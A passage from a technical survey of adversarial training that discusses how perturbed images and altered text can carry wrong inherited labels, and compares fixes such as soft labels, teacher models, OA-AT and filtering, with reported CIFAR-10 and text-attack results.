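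They prove that this can remove a conflict between labels. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a distance ε apart and from different classes. At the first input, training combines the correct label from unaltered examples with the wrong label from attacked copies of the second. If the attacked copies have hard labels, the model predicts the more common input's class for both inputs and so misclassifies the rarer one. If their labels are partly uniform, only the remaining share $\lambda(\epsilon)$ counts against the correct class. The model then classifies both inputs correctly if $\lambda(\epsilon)$ is below the ratio of the smaller input probability to the larger, and the formula above makes $\lambda(\epsilon)$ zero.

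The same change works in the example with points at +1 and −1. With ε = 1.5, the attacked positive point at −0.5 gets a label of 50% for each class, and the unaltered points raise the weight to about 2. The model is then 88% confident on the original points and 73% confident at −0.5, where it predicts "negative". A confidence threshold between 73% and 88% accepts the original points and rejects the attacked ones.

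On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues found that confidence-calibrated training had a clean error of 10.1% before any rejection, against 19.4% for ordinary adversarial training. Among images that an attacker could get past the rejection threshold, its error at the training budget of 0.03 was 68.4%, against 59.9% for ordinary adversarial training with the same option of rejecting inputs. Confidence-calibrated training did much better against kinds of attack that were not used to train either network. With an $\ell_2$ attack of size 2, its error was 52.2%, against 98.3% for ordinary adversarial training.

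None of these formulas measures how far the image is from the true boundary. In the example of a grey patch with brightness 0.40 and a true boundary at 0.50, a perturbation of 0.10 should produce a label of 50% "dark". A patch that starts at 0.20 is still clearly dark after the same perturbation, but a formula based only on the perturbation's size would give it the same label. Customized training adds another error, because it gives the largest budgets, and hence the softest labels, to the images for which it is hardest to make the model err.

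### Labels from a trained model

A trained model can at least estimate whether a perturbed frog looks more like a deer or a truck. Dong, Liu and Shang, who proved the result about noisy labels, use such a model to correct them. They first train a teacher with ordinary adversarial training. Then they train a new network of the same design, and label each of its perturbed images with

$$\lambda\,f(x';T)+(1-\lambda)\,y,\qquad f(x';T)_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

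where $z$ are the teacher's scores for the perturbed image. A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the teacher less confident, and the mixing weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the label comes from the teacher.

Suppose the teacher gives the attacked frog the same 70%, 26% and 0.5% as before. The values fitted for CIFAR-10, $T=1.47$ and $\lambda=0.8$, change the label as follows:

| | Frog | Deer | Each other class | Distance from the truth |
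|---|---|---|---|---|
| inherited label | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.40 |
| best smoothed label | 60% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.36 |
| teacher's prediction | 70% | 26% | 0.5% | 0.14 |
| after the temperature | 56% | 29% | 1.9% | 0.16 |
| after mixing | 65% | 23% | 1.6% | 0.17 |

The final label is much closer to the truth than smoothing could make it, but in this case the teacher's raw prediction was closer still. The method uses the same $T$ and $\lambda$ for the whole dataset, so it can improve labels on average but still make the label for a particular image worse. To support sharing these values, Dong, Liu and Shang used a synthetic dataset with known true probabilities and found that the best values were similar for almost all examples.

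They also prove that some temperature makes the label at least as close to the truth as the teacher's prediction when the teacher is right, and that some mixing weight does the same when the teacher is wrong. Neither theorem guarantees an improvement, because both allow equality and so already hold with $T=1$ and $\lambda=1$, which leave the prediction unchanged.

Dong, Liu and Shang choose the values that minimise the average negative log-probability that the mixed label assigns to the true class of each perturbed validation image. In theory, this average is lowest when the mixed label matches the true distribution. But CIFAR-10 only includes labels for the original images, so the choice can't be checked against what the perturbed images show.

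The fitted values worked better than a common default of $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Under AutoAttack, the gap between the best and the last checkpoint was 5.93 points with inherited labels, 2.43 with the default, and 0.25 with the fitted values. On CIFAR-100, the gap fell from 5.04 points to 0.12. The main drawback is that producing the teacher requires a complete adversarial training run.

Two methods avoid that cost by using the network's own earlier predictions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, apply temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average $p_i$ of the predictions for each training image and penalises departures from it:

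$$p_i\leftarrow\eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)f(x_i),\qquad \text{loss}=\ell(f(x'_i),y_i)+w\,\lVert f(x'_i)-\hat p_i\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled to sum to 1. With $\eta=0.9$, the latest epoch contributes a tenth of the average. The weight $w$ rises to 30 during training. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) starts the penalty near the first drop in the learning rate, when robust overfitting usually begins.

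The average comes from predictions on the unaltered image, so it doesn't describe the perturbed one. If the network always classified the original as a frog with high confidence, the penalty pulls its prediction toward "frog" even when the perturbed image looks like a deer. Temporal ensembling makes the training target less strict for images that are difficult for the network to classify. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that a hard label is too confident for these images, and that the difficulty comes from the data. When they trained two networks separately and ranked the training images by adversarial loss, the rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

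They also tried discarding suspicious examples through co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each passes the other only the examples it considers correctly labelled. This reduced overfitting too, but its best robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.60%, against 50.59% with temporal ensembling. They attribute the gap to the loss of training data.

Self-guided label refinement, the method that Li and colleagues introduced in *Soften to Defend*, does use predictions on the perturbed image. It blends them with those on the original, averages the result over time, and mixes that average $\tilde p_t$ with the hard label:

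$$y_t=r\,\tilde p_t+(1-r)\,y,\qquad \tilde p_t=\alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\big[\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')\big]$$

The averaging matters because the network grows more confident in its mistakes as training goes on. Relying too much on the predictions lowers accuracy. In one series of runs, robust accuracy rose from 43.7% at $r=0$ to 54.9% at $r=0.2$, then fell to 48.3% at $r=0.8$, where clean accuracy was only 69.1%.

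To test the method on labels that were certainly wrong, Li and colleagues assigned random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set. A network trained with hard labels eventually memorised nearly all of the random labels, but with refined labels its training accuracy stayed below 60%, the share of labels left unchanged. But random errors are easier to resist than those an attack produces, because they are spread across all classes, while an attack tends to push many images of one class toward the same few similar classes. The paper's main guarantee of noise tolerance also assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

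*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) introduces helper-based adversarial training (HAT), which leaves the perturbed image's label unchanged and adds a second example with twice the perturbation. HAT labels this example, $x+2\delta$, with the class that an ordinary, non-robust network predicts at $x+\delta$. These helper examples keep the model's decision boundary from moving too far from the original images, and they raised clean accuracy with little loss of robustness.

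For the grey patch, suppose the perturbation is 0.06 and the ordinary network switches to "light" at 0.45. The network predicts "light" for the perturbed input at 0.46, so the helper example at 0.52 gets that label, which is right. If the perturbation were 0.04 and the network switched at 0.42, the helper example at 0.48 would also be labelled "light", which is wrong. Ordinary networks tend to switch too early, which is what makes them easy to attack.

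### Letting the correct answer vary within the ball

Some researchers trace the problem to the definition of robustness. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, compare two kinds of robust error, where $p$ is the true label distribution and $p_\theta$ the model's:

$$R_{\text{old}}=\mathbb E\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big),\qquad R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb E\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)$$

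KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and is zero only if they are equal. The old definition compares the prediction at $x'$ with the truth at $x$, while SCORE (self-consistent robust error) compares it with the truth at $x'$.

Under the old definition of robust error, a perfect model isn't optimal. In the earlier example of two normally distributed classes, an input at 1 is almost certainly positive and one at −0.5 has a 2% chance of being positive. With a perturbation budget of 1.5, a model that outputs these exact probabilities has a robust error of about 4.0 at $x=1$ under the old definition, but its SCORE is zero.

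Nobody can compute SCORE on real images, because it requires the true distribution at every perturbed point. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL divergence with a true distance $D$, for which the triangle inequality gives

$$|R^D_{\text{old}}-C|\;\le\;R^D_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R^D_{\text{old}}+C$$

The constant $C$ is the average of the largest change in the true distribution within the ball. Lowering the old error lowers an upper limit on SCORE, but once the old error falls below $C$, the left side of the inequality starts to grow because the model has become smoother than the true distribution. In a one-dimensional experiment with $C\approx0.12$, SCORE began to rise at about this point, while the training loss was still falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting may work the same way.

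The practical method still trains on inherited labels, so it doesn't correct them, but it limits their influence by using squared error instead of KL divergence. With two classes, let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the inherited label. The gradient with respect to the gap between the two class scores has magnitude $1-q$ for cross-entropy and $4q(1-q)^2$ for squared error. These are equal at $q=0.5$, but at $q=0.02$ they are 0.98 and 0.08. The smaller gradient helps when the model is right and the label is wrong, but it slows learning when the model is wrong.

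Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, split each class into one for unaltered inputs and one for perturbed inputs, which makes 20 classes for CIFAR-10. Predictions of "unaltered frog" and "perturbed frog" both count as "frog". They report clean accuracy of about 95%, close to that of ordinary training.

With a budget of 1.5 in the two-point example, the line now has an unaltered negative at −1, a perturbed positive at −0.5, a perturbed negative at 0.5 and an unaltered positive at 1. The extra classes let a sufficiently flexible model fit all four points, so the labels no longer conflict. But the inherited labels are still wrong, so the model will classify a real negative input at −0.5 as positive.

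### Which gains hold under AutoAttack

Soft labels reduce a model's confidence, and this can make a robustness test less reliable. The methods that tie the label to the perturbation show large differences between attacks. The figures here are for Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the first three rows from Lee and colleagues and the other two from Cheng and colleagues:

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | Score-difference attack |
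|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary adversarial training | 86.88% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| label smoothing, 80% on the labelled class | 87.28% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
| vertex mixup | 93.24% | 58.23% | 53.63% |
| customized training | 93.48% | 73.38% | 61.88% |
| customized training with a score-difference loss | 89.61% | 73.16% | 71.67% |

Vertex mixup loses nearly five points when the attack uses a different loss function, and customized training loses more than eleven. The gap disappears in the last row, but only because the training loss there includes the same quantity that the attack maximises. A robust accuracy of 73% would also nearly match the leading AutoAttack score, which Bartoldson and colleagues achieved with a much larger network, so a weak test is the more likely explanation.

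Lee and colleagues warn that vertex mixup may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training. They combined it with Feature Scatter and reported 82.31% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but Feature Scatter alone had only about 37% accuracy under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests. On CIFAR-100, the combined network was slightly more accurate after a one-step attack (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%), which suggests that the gradient pointed the attack in the wrong direction.

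Stutz and colleagues tested confidence-calibrated training much more carefully, running seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and counting the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the best single run produced an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together produced 39.1%. For a network trained with hard labels on the same mix of clean and perturbed images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The best single run therefore found most of the error in the hard-label network but missed much of it in the confidence-calibrated one.

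The methods that take labels from a model have AutoAttack results, all for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Study | Label | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Liu and Shang | inherited | 82.67% | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| | teacher with fitted $T$ and $\lambda$ | 84.26% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues | inherited | 83.75% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
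| | smoothed | 82.68% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| | temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| Li and colleagues | inherited | 80.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| | smoothed | 82.2% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| | self-guided refinement | 82.9% | 51.2% | 50.2% |

These gains remain under AutoAttack but are smaller than under PGD. In Li and colleagues' tests, smoothing added 3.0 points at the best checkpoint under 20-step PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack, while self-guided refinement added 5.7 and 3.5. The benefit is largest at the end of training, where model-made labels add 7 to 10 points, compared with only 2 to 4 for someone who already stops at the best checkpoint.

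Pang and colleagues also tested their squared-error loss with AutoAttack. They report top-ranked results on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the help of a million generated training images.

### Whether the new labels are more accurate

A teacher trained on inherited labels may repeat them. Adversarially trained networks can reach almost 100% robust accuracy on their own training images, and a teacher that has done so will predict the inherited label for nearly every perturbed version of those images. Suppose the grey patch, whose inherited label is "dark", ends at 0.55, where it is light. If the teacher gives "dark" 80%, the mixed label with $\lambda=0.8$ is 84% "dark". If the teacher has learned the true boundary and gives "dark" only 10%, the mixed label is 28% "dark" and so favours the correct class. With two classes and this weight, the mixed label favours the other class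 only when the teacher gives the inherited class less than 37.5%.

Most soft-label methods cannot make another class more likely than the one inherited from the clean input. This is true of label smoothing, vertex mixup, and self-guided refinement at $r=0.2$, which keeps at least 80% of the probability on the inherited class. That refinement setting still had the highest robust accuracy and the largest gain in Li and colleagues' comparison, so the gain must come from lower confidence and not from replacing wrong classes with right ones.

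Softening the labels could help even if every inherited label were correct. Wei, Guo and Wang blame robust overfitting on the loss of features that classes share. A soft label that leaves some probability for "truck" on a picture of a car would help preserve those features.

Methods that leave the labels unchanged can do as well. Li and colleagues' comparison included adversarial weight perturbation, which keeps the inherited labels and trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.6% at the best checkpoint and 49.9% at the last, almost the same as temporal ensembling.

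A direct test would compare the soft labels with people's judgements of the same perturbed images. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, few labels may have the wrong class. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, about 3% of all test images clearly took on the class that the network predicted. Larger budgets should produce more such images. For those budgets, Addepalli and colleagues mix the target for images whose meaning may have changed, as part of a method that also restricts the attack.

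## Restricting the attack to perturbations that preserve meaning

The fixes so far change the label or the size of the perturbation. Another approach restricts the attack to perturbations that mislead the model but don't change what a person sees in the image. The label inherited from the original image would then be right even at a large perturbation budget. Nobody labels the perturbed images during training, so these methods need a substitute for human judgement.

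### Attacking a smoothed label

Lee, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, changed only the loss that the attack maximises. Their method, SPAT, runs PGD against a label smoothed by a share $s$:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;-(1-s)\log p_y(x+\delta)-\frac{s}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne y}\log p_k(x+\delta)$$

In its simplest form, SPAT uses a smoothed label to compute the attack but still uses the hard inherited label for the training update. Ordinary label smoothing computes the attack with the hard label and trains on the smoothed one.

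An attack on a hard label can increase the loss only by lowering the probability of the labelled class, so it erases features of that class and adds features of others. When the label is smoothed, the attack can also increase the loss by lowering the probabilities of the other classes. Lee and colleagues argue that this shifts the attack from pixels that matter only to the labelled class to pixels that all the classes share, which should do less to change what the image shows.

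The gradient suggests a simpler explanation. The attack pushes the score of each class by an amount proportional to the model's probability for that class minus the target. These are the pushes for a picture of a frog, with ten classes:

| Model's prediction | Class | Hard label | Smoothed, $s=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsure | frog, 60% | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| | deer, 30% | +0.30 | +0.28 |
| | each other class, 1.25% | +0.01 | −0.01 |
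| confident | frog, 95% | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| | deer, 3% | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| | each other class, 0.25% | less than +0.01 | −0.02 |

A pixel change that raised all ten scores equally wouldn't change any probability, so the attack gains nothing from features that every class shares equally. Smoothing mainly reduces how strongly the attack lowers the "frog" score. If the model already gives "frog" a probability above $1-s$, the attack raises that score instead, which makes the picture more recognisable as a frog.

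Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this. Ordinary networks tend to be very confident, and one kept 80.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD when the attack used $s=0.01$. The attack on an adversarially trained network, which is less confident, weakened gradually as $s$ grew. The paper's example images at 32/255 look more like their original class when $s$ is larger, but any weaker attack could have that effect.

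For Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SPAT was combined with TRADES and with MART, a method that gives more weight to images on which the model is unsure:

| Method | Clean | 20-step PGD | Score-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.97% | 57.32% | 54.38% |
| TRADES with SPAT | 84.60% | 58.22% | 54.97% |
| MART | 83.70% | 58.46% | 53.28% |
| MART with SPAT | 81.93% | 59.59% | 51.57% |

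SPAT lowered clean accuracy in both cases, although removing wrong labels should raise it. Adding SPAT to MART raised accuracy under PGD by a point but lowered it under the other attack by almost two. On CIFAR-100, MART with SPAT did better than MART alone in all three columns, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The paper has no AutoAttack results.

In a separate experiment with plain PGD training, clean accuracy rose with $s$. Robust accuracy at a test budget of 8/255 was highest with no smoothing for a training budget of 4/255, with $s=0.2$ for 8/255 and with $s=0.4$ for 16/255. We would expect this if larger budgets produce more wrong labels. But a larger $s$ also weakens the attack, which could help at 16/255 simply because that training budget exceeds the test budget. At $s=1$ the attack always favours the correct class, and training failed, with 32.44% clean and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

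### Separate treatment for perturbations that change the class

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT) for budgets such as 16/255, at which some perturbations change the label a person (the "oracle") would give the image. Ideally, the model would keep its prediction when that label stays the same and switch to the new class when it changes. There is no requirement for images that nobody can label.

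Sorting the images by hand would be too slow, so OA-AT uses two attacks that should each produce mostly one kind. On CIFAR-10, with a final budget of 16/255, training goes as follows:

1. The budget stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises steadily to 16/255.
2. Until it reaches 12/255, three quarters of the way through, the model trains on ordinary attacks. It learns to give each perturbed image the same prediction as the clean one.
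3. After that, updates alternate between the two attacks.
4. To produce images that may have changed class, PGD raises the loss within a reference budget of at least 16/255. OA-AT then clips the resulting perturbation $\hat\delta$ to the current budget, giving $\tilde\delta$, and trains the model's prediction on $x+\tilde\delta$ toward the mixed target
$$\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)f(x+\hat\delta).$$
5. To produce images that keep their class, the attack instead maximises
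$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta),$$
and the model learns to match its prediction on the clean image.

Every update also trains the model on the clean image with its original label. During the last quarter, $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.8 and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the change from ordinary training is gradual.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two images look. It runs both through a neural network and adds up the distances between the network's internal outputs. In OA-AT, this network is a running average of the model being trained. The penalty steers the attack toward perturbations that raise the loss without changing those internal outputs much.

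The mixed target relies on the tendency of attacks on robust models to add real features of another class. Suppose the model gives a clean picture 90% "frog" and 5% "deer", and the heavily perturbed version 30% "frog" and 60% "deer". With $\alpha=0.8$, the target is 78% "frog" and 16% "deer". The target favours "deer" only if the clean picture's lead for "frog" is less than a quarter of the perturbed picture's lead for "deer", which requires a clean lead below 25 percentage points. For most images, the mixed target therefore makes the model less certain of the original class but still ranks that class first.

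The switch at 12/255 is also somewhat late. Addepalli and colleagues describe perturbations below that level as imperceptible, but elsewhere in the paper they put the limit for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Results against adversarial weight perturbation

OA-AT builds on TRADES combined with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), and that combination is also the main baseline. In the results for CIFAR-10, RayS is another attack that doesn't use gradients:

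| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square and RayS, 16/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | AWP | 80.47% | 49.87% | 27.20% | 19.66% |
| | OA-AT | 80.24% | 50.88% | 29.56% | 22.73% |
| Wide ResNet (WRN-34-10) | AWP | 85.36% | 56.17% | 30.87% | 23.74% |
| | OA-AT | 85.32% | 58.04% | 35.31% | 26.93% |

OA-AT was more robust in every comparison and had almost the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.91% to 94.61% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 75.72% to 77.96%. Training a ResNet-18 took slightly over seven hours with either method.

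Part of OA-AT's gain comes from doubling the image perturbation in the step that perturbs the weights, rather than from how it handles changes in meaning. Removing this doubling lowered ResNet-18's robust accuracy under GAMA at 8/255 by 0.9 points, from 51.40% to 50.50%. Removing both the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target lowered it by almost the same amount, to 50.49%. OA-AT's lead over AWP on this measure is only 1.3 points.

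### How to read the ablation

The trade-off is clearer at 16/255. Addepalli and colleagues removed the parts one at a time from the ResNet-18 version:

| Version | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |
| no LPIPS penalty | 78.47% | 50.60% | 24.05% | 31.37% |
| no mixed target | 79.29% | 50.60% | 23.65% | 31.23% |
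| neither | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
| neither, with the budget fixed at 16/255 | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |

The rising budget does more for clean accuracy than the two parts concerned with meaning. It adds 5.5 points, and together they add 3.1.

Those two parts also lower robust accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 2.2 points. Some of this drop could be an improvement, because robust accuracy counts the original label as correct even when the perturbation has changed the image's true class.

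Out of 1,000 attacked images, the version with neither part gives the original label to about 249 and full OA-AT to 227. Suppose 100 of the images have really changed class, and the first model keeps the original label on 60 of those and OA-AT on 30. Of the 900 images that kept their class, the first model then classifies 189 correctly and OA-AT 197, so OA-AT is more robust. If OA-AT instead keeps the original label on 50 of the changed images, it classifies only 177 of the 900 correctly and is less robust.

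OA-AT does better than the other model on images whose meaning is unchanged only if it predicts something other than the original label on at least 23 more of the changed images. For simplicity, this calculation uses the same images for both models, although GAMA attacks each model separately. Nobody counted the changed images, so we can't tell from the ablation whether OA-AT does better on the unchanged ones.

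Square Attack is a partial check, because its perturbations at 16/255 usually leave the class unchanged. OA-AT loses 0.85 points under this attack, so at least part of the trade is probably a real loss of robustness. The Wide ResNet results are more favourable. Adding the LPIPS penalty raised clean accuracy from 83.47% to 85.32% and accuracy under Square from 36.68% to 36.93%, while accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 fell from 27.21% to 26.93%. We would expect this pattern if the penalty mainly removed images with wrong labels, but both differences in accuracy under attack are less than 0.3 points.

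### When the perceptual measure is wrong

An attack that keeps LPIPS low is useful only if a low value means that people see the same thing. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits the attack with LPIPS instead of a pixel budget. It reports that LPIPS correlates well with human judgement for every type of perturbation it examined. The resulting training method more than doubled accuracy against a combination of five kinds of attack not used in training.

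Such measures are neural networks, however, and an attack can fool them too. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested this with sets of three images. The measure has to pick which of two images people found more similar to a third, and the attack alters the third. CLIP, one of the networks they used, learns to match images with captions:

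| Measure | Correct, no attack | Correct, attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, a leading perceptual measure | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS with adversarial training | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with adversarial training | 92.3% | 81.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the attack reverses nearly all of DreamSim's choices. Adversarial training made CLIP agree with people more often even without an attack. On another dataset, made up of small image patches, the same robust CLIP measure still fell from 74.1% to 26.8%.

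This matters for OA-AT because its attack searches for images with a high loss and a low perceptual distance, and so may find images for which the distance measure is wrong. The CLIP results support OA-AT's choice of a robust network to compute LPIPS. Addepalli and colleagues made that choice after finding that LPIPS could separate perturbations that change the class from those that preserve it when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with an ordinary one. But they counted all perturbations made against a robust model as changing the class and all those made against an ordinary model as preserving it. The test therefore doesn't show that LPIPS matches people's judgments of which images changed class.

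They also offer a proof that the attack preserves the class if $\lambda$ is large enough. The proof assumes that any change in the class a person sees produces a large change in the network's internal outputs, which is what needs to be shown. The theorem can also hold simply because a very large $\lambda$ leaves the image almost unchanged, and their pictures show attacks that fail to fool the model when $\lambda$ is too high.

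LPIPS may not be essential. They also tried replacing it with a network trained to tell whether a perturbation was made for the image it accompanies or for a different one. This gave 80.56% clean accuracy and 50.75% robust accuracy under GAMA at 8/255, close to the results of the full method.

### When the model's own prediction is wrong

The mixed target uses the model's prediction on a heavily perturbed image to estimate what a person would see in it. This estimate is unreliable because the attack optimised the image to change that same prediction.

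The pictures that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues generated to make robust models disagree illustrate the risk. Two of four models gave different answers for each picture, and people chose between those answers. The four models matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time on pictures made to target them, no better than chance, while the majority answer of other participants matched 85.0–86.8% of the time. The design didn't force this result, since in a simulation where people's judgements followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5–87.9%.

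The four models agreed with people more often, 64.6–72.0% of the time, on pictures made to target other models. A separate network might therefore estimate the changed label better than the model under attack. In a comparison of 17 other models, the more robust ones were not noticeably closer to people. The pictures had no pixel budget, so the size of the error in OA-AT could be quite different.

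The two substitutes for human judgement can also fail together. Suppose the grey patch again has a true boundary at 0.50, but the model switches to "light" only at 0.60. If the model's internal outputs hardly change between 0.40 and 0.55, LPIPS is low and does little to steer OA-AT's attack away from 0.55. The model still predicts "dark" at 0.55, so if the reference perturbation doesn't go past 0.60, the mixed target is also "dark" and both kinds of update use the wrong label.

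### Larger changes to images

Some recent attacks recolour or regenerate an image with no limit on how much the pixels change. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) counts such an attack as successful only if people assign the altered image to the same class as the original and do not notice the alteration. OA-AT needs only the first requirement.

Fazlija and colleagues tested whether 346 participants noticed the changes made by six attacks, three that change colours and three that use image generators. None of the attacks produced images that looked unmodified to the participants. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks, so it could serve as a rough first screen. These results don't show how many images changed class, since a person may notice a strange colour and still recognise the object.

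Some training methods now include changes of this kind. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face-recognition networks on faces with bounded changes of style and small added pixel perturbations. It makes the style changes with a fast version of its own attack. The limit on style changes serves a similar purpose to a pixel budget, but the label is correct only if the edited face still shows the same person.

### Word swaps that change the right answer

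In text, replacing one word can change the correct label. Many attacks replace words with supposed synonyms and assume the label stays the same. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this assumption with 378 participants and nine attacks on reviews labelled positive or negative. People gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. For the BAE and CLARE attacks, the figure was 55.4%, close to chance. For TextFooler it was 85.9%, which was not significantly different from the figure for unaltered text.

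Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found that training on synonyms can make the opposite error more common. Their models decide how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other. A synonym swap should leave the answer unchanged, while an antonym swap, such as "difference" to "sameness", should usually change it. The table shows how often each kind of swap fooled a BERT language model:

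| Training | Accuracy | Fooled by synonyms | Fooled by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER, robust training on synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Balanced training uses both kinds of swap. It pulls the model's internal representation of the synonym version toward that of the original and pushes that of the antonym version away. Like OA-AT, it separates changes that should preserve the answer from changes that shouldn't, and gives up some of the usual robustness in exchange. It assumes that synonym swaps preserve the answer and antonym swaps change it, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge can be wrong. For example, if a sentence praises the weather and suggests going outside, replacing "great" with "bad" leaves the suggestion intact, so the sentence still implies that the speaker wants outdoor activities.

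### Filtering altered text before training

Another option is to generate altered text freely and discard examples whose meaning has changed. *TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) does this for toxic-comment classifiers. One attack turned a complaint about "incompetent idiots running Seattle" into one about "capable geeks", which is no longer toxic but keeps its "toxic" label.

They started with 936,742 altered comments and removed duplicates and comments with poor grammar or unnatural wording. They then kept only the comments that both a prompted language model and a separately trained classifier judged toxic, which left 264,672. In samples of 200, people judged 88.53% of the original set toxic and 94.17% of the final set.

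The final toxicity check removed about 137,000 comments and raised the toxic share of the set from 87.97% to 94.17%. If the samples are representative, roughly 104,000 of the discarded comments were in fact toxic, so the check removed about three good examples for each bad one. The prompted language model alone was only 76% accurate.

Filtering had a small effect on training. Attacks fooled the DistilBERT classifier on 74.99% of the filtered test comments before adversarial training, 16.55% after training on unfiltered examples and 14.58% after training on filtered ones. For the detoxify classifier, the figures were 54.28%, 22.92% and 23.25%. Most of the unfiltered examples already had the right label, which may be why removing some of the wrong ones changed so little.

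Automatic filters can also fail on the text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges of harmful output with human labels and found that the judges' performance fell to near chance because of shifts in the text caused by attacks and by differences between models.

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used human labels to choose the attacks instead. Annotators checked 690 claims that a language model had rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques, 30 claims for each. The study dropped every technique that kept the original label in 80% of cases or fewer. The 15 remaining techniques kept the label in 90.22% of cases, and most failures made the claim impossible to verify rather than reversing it.
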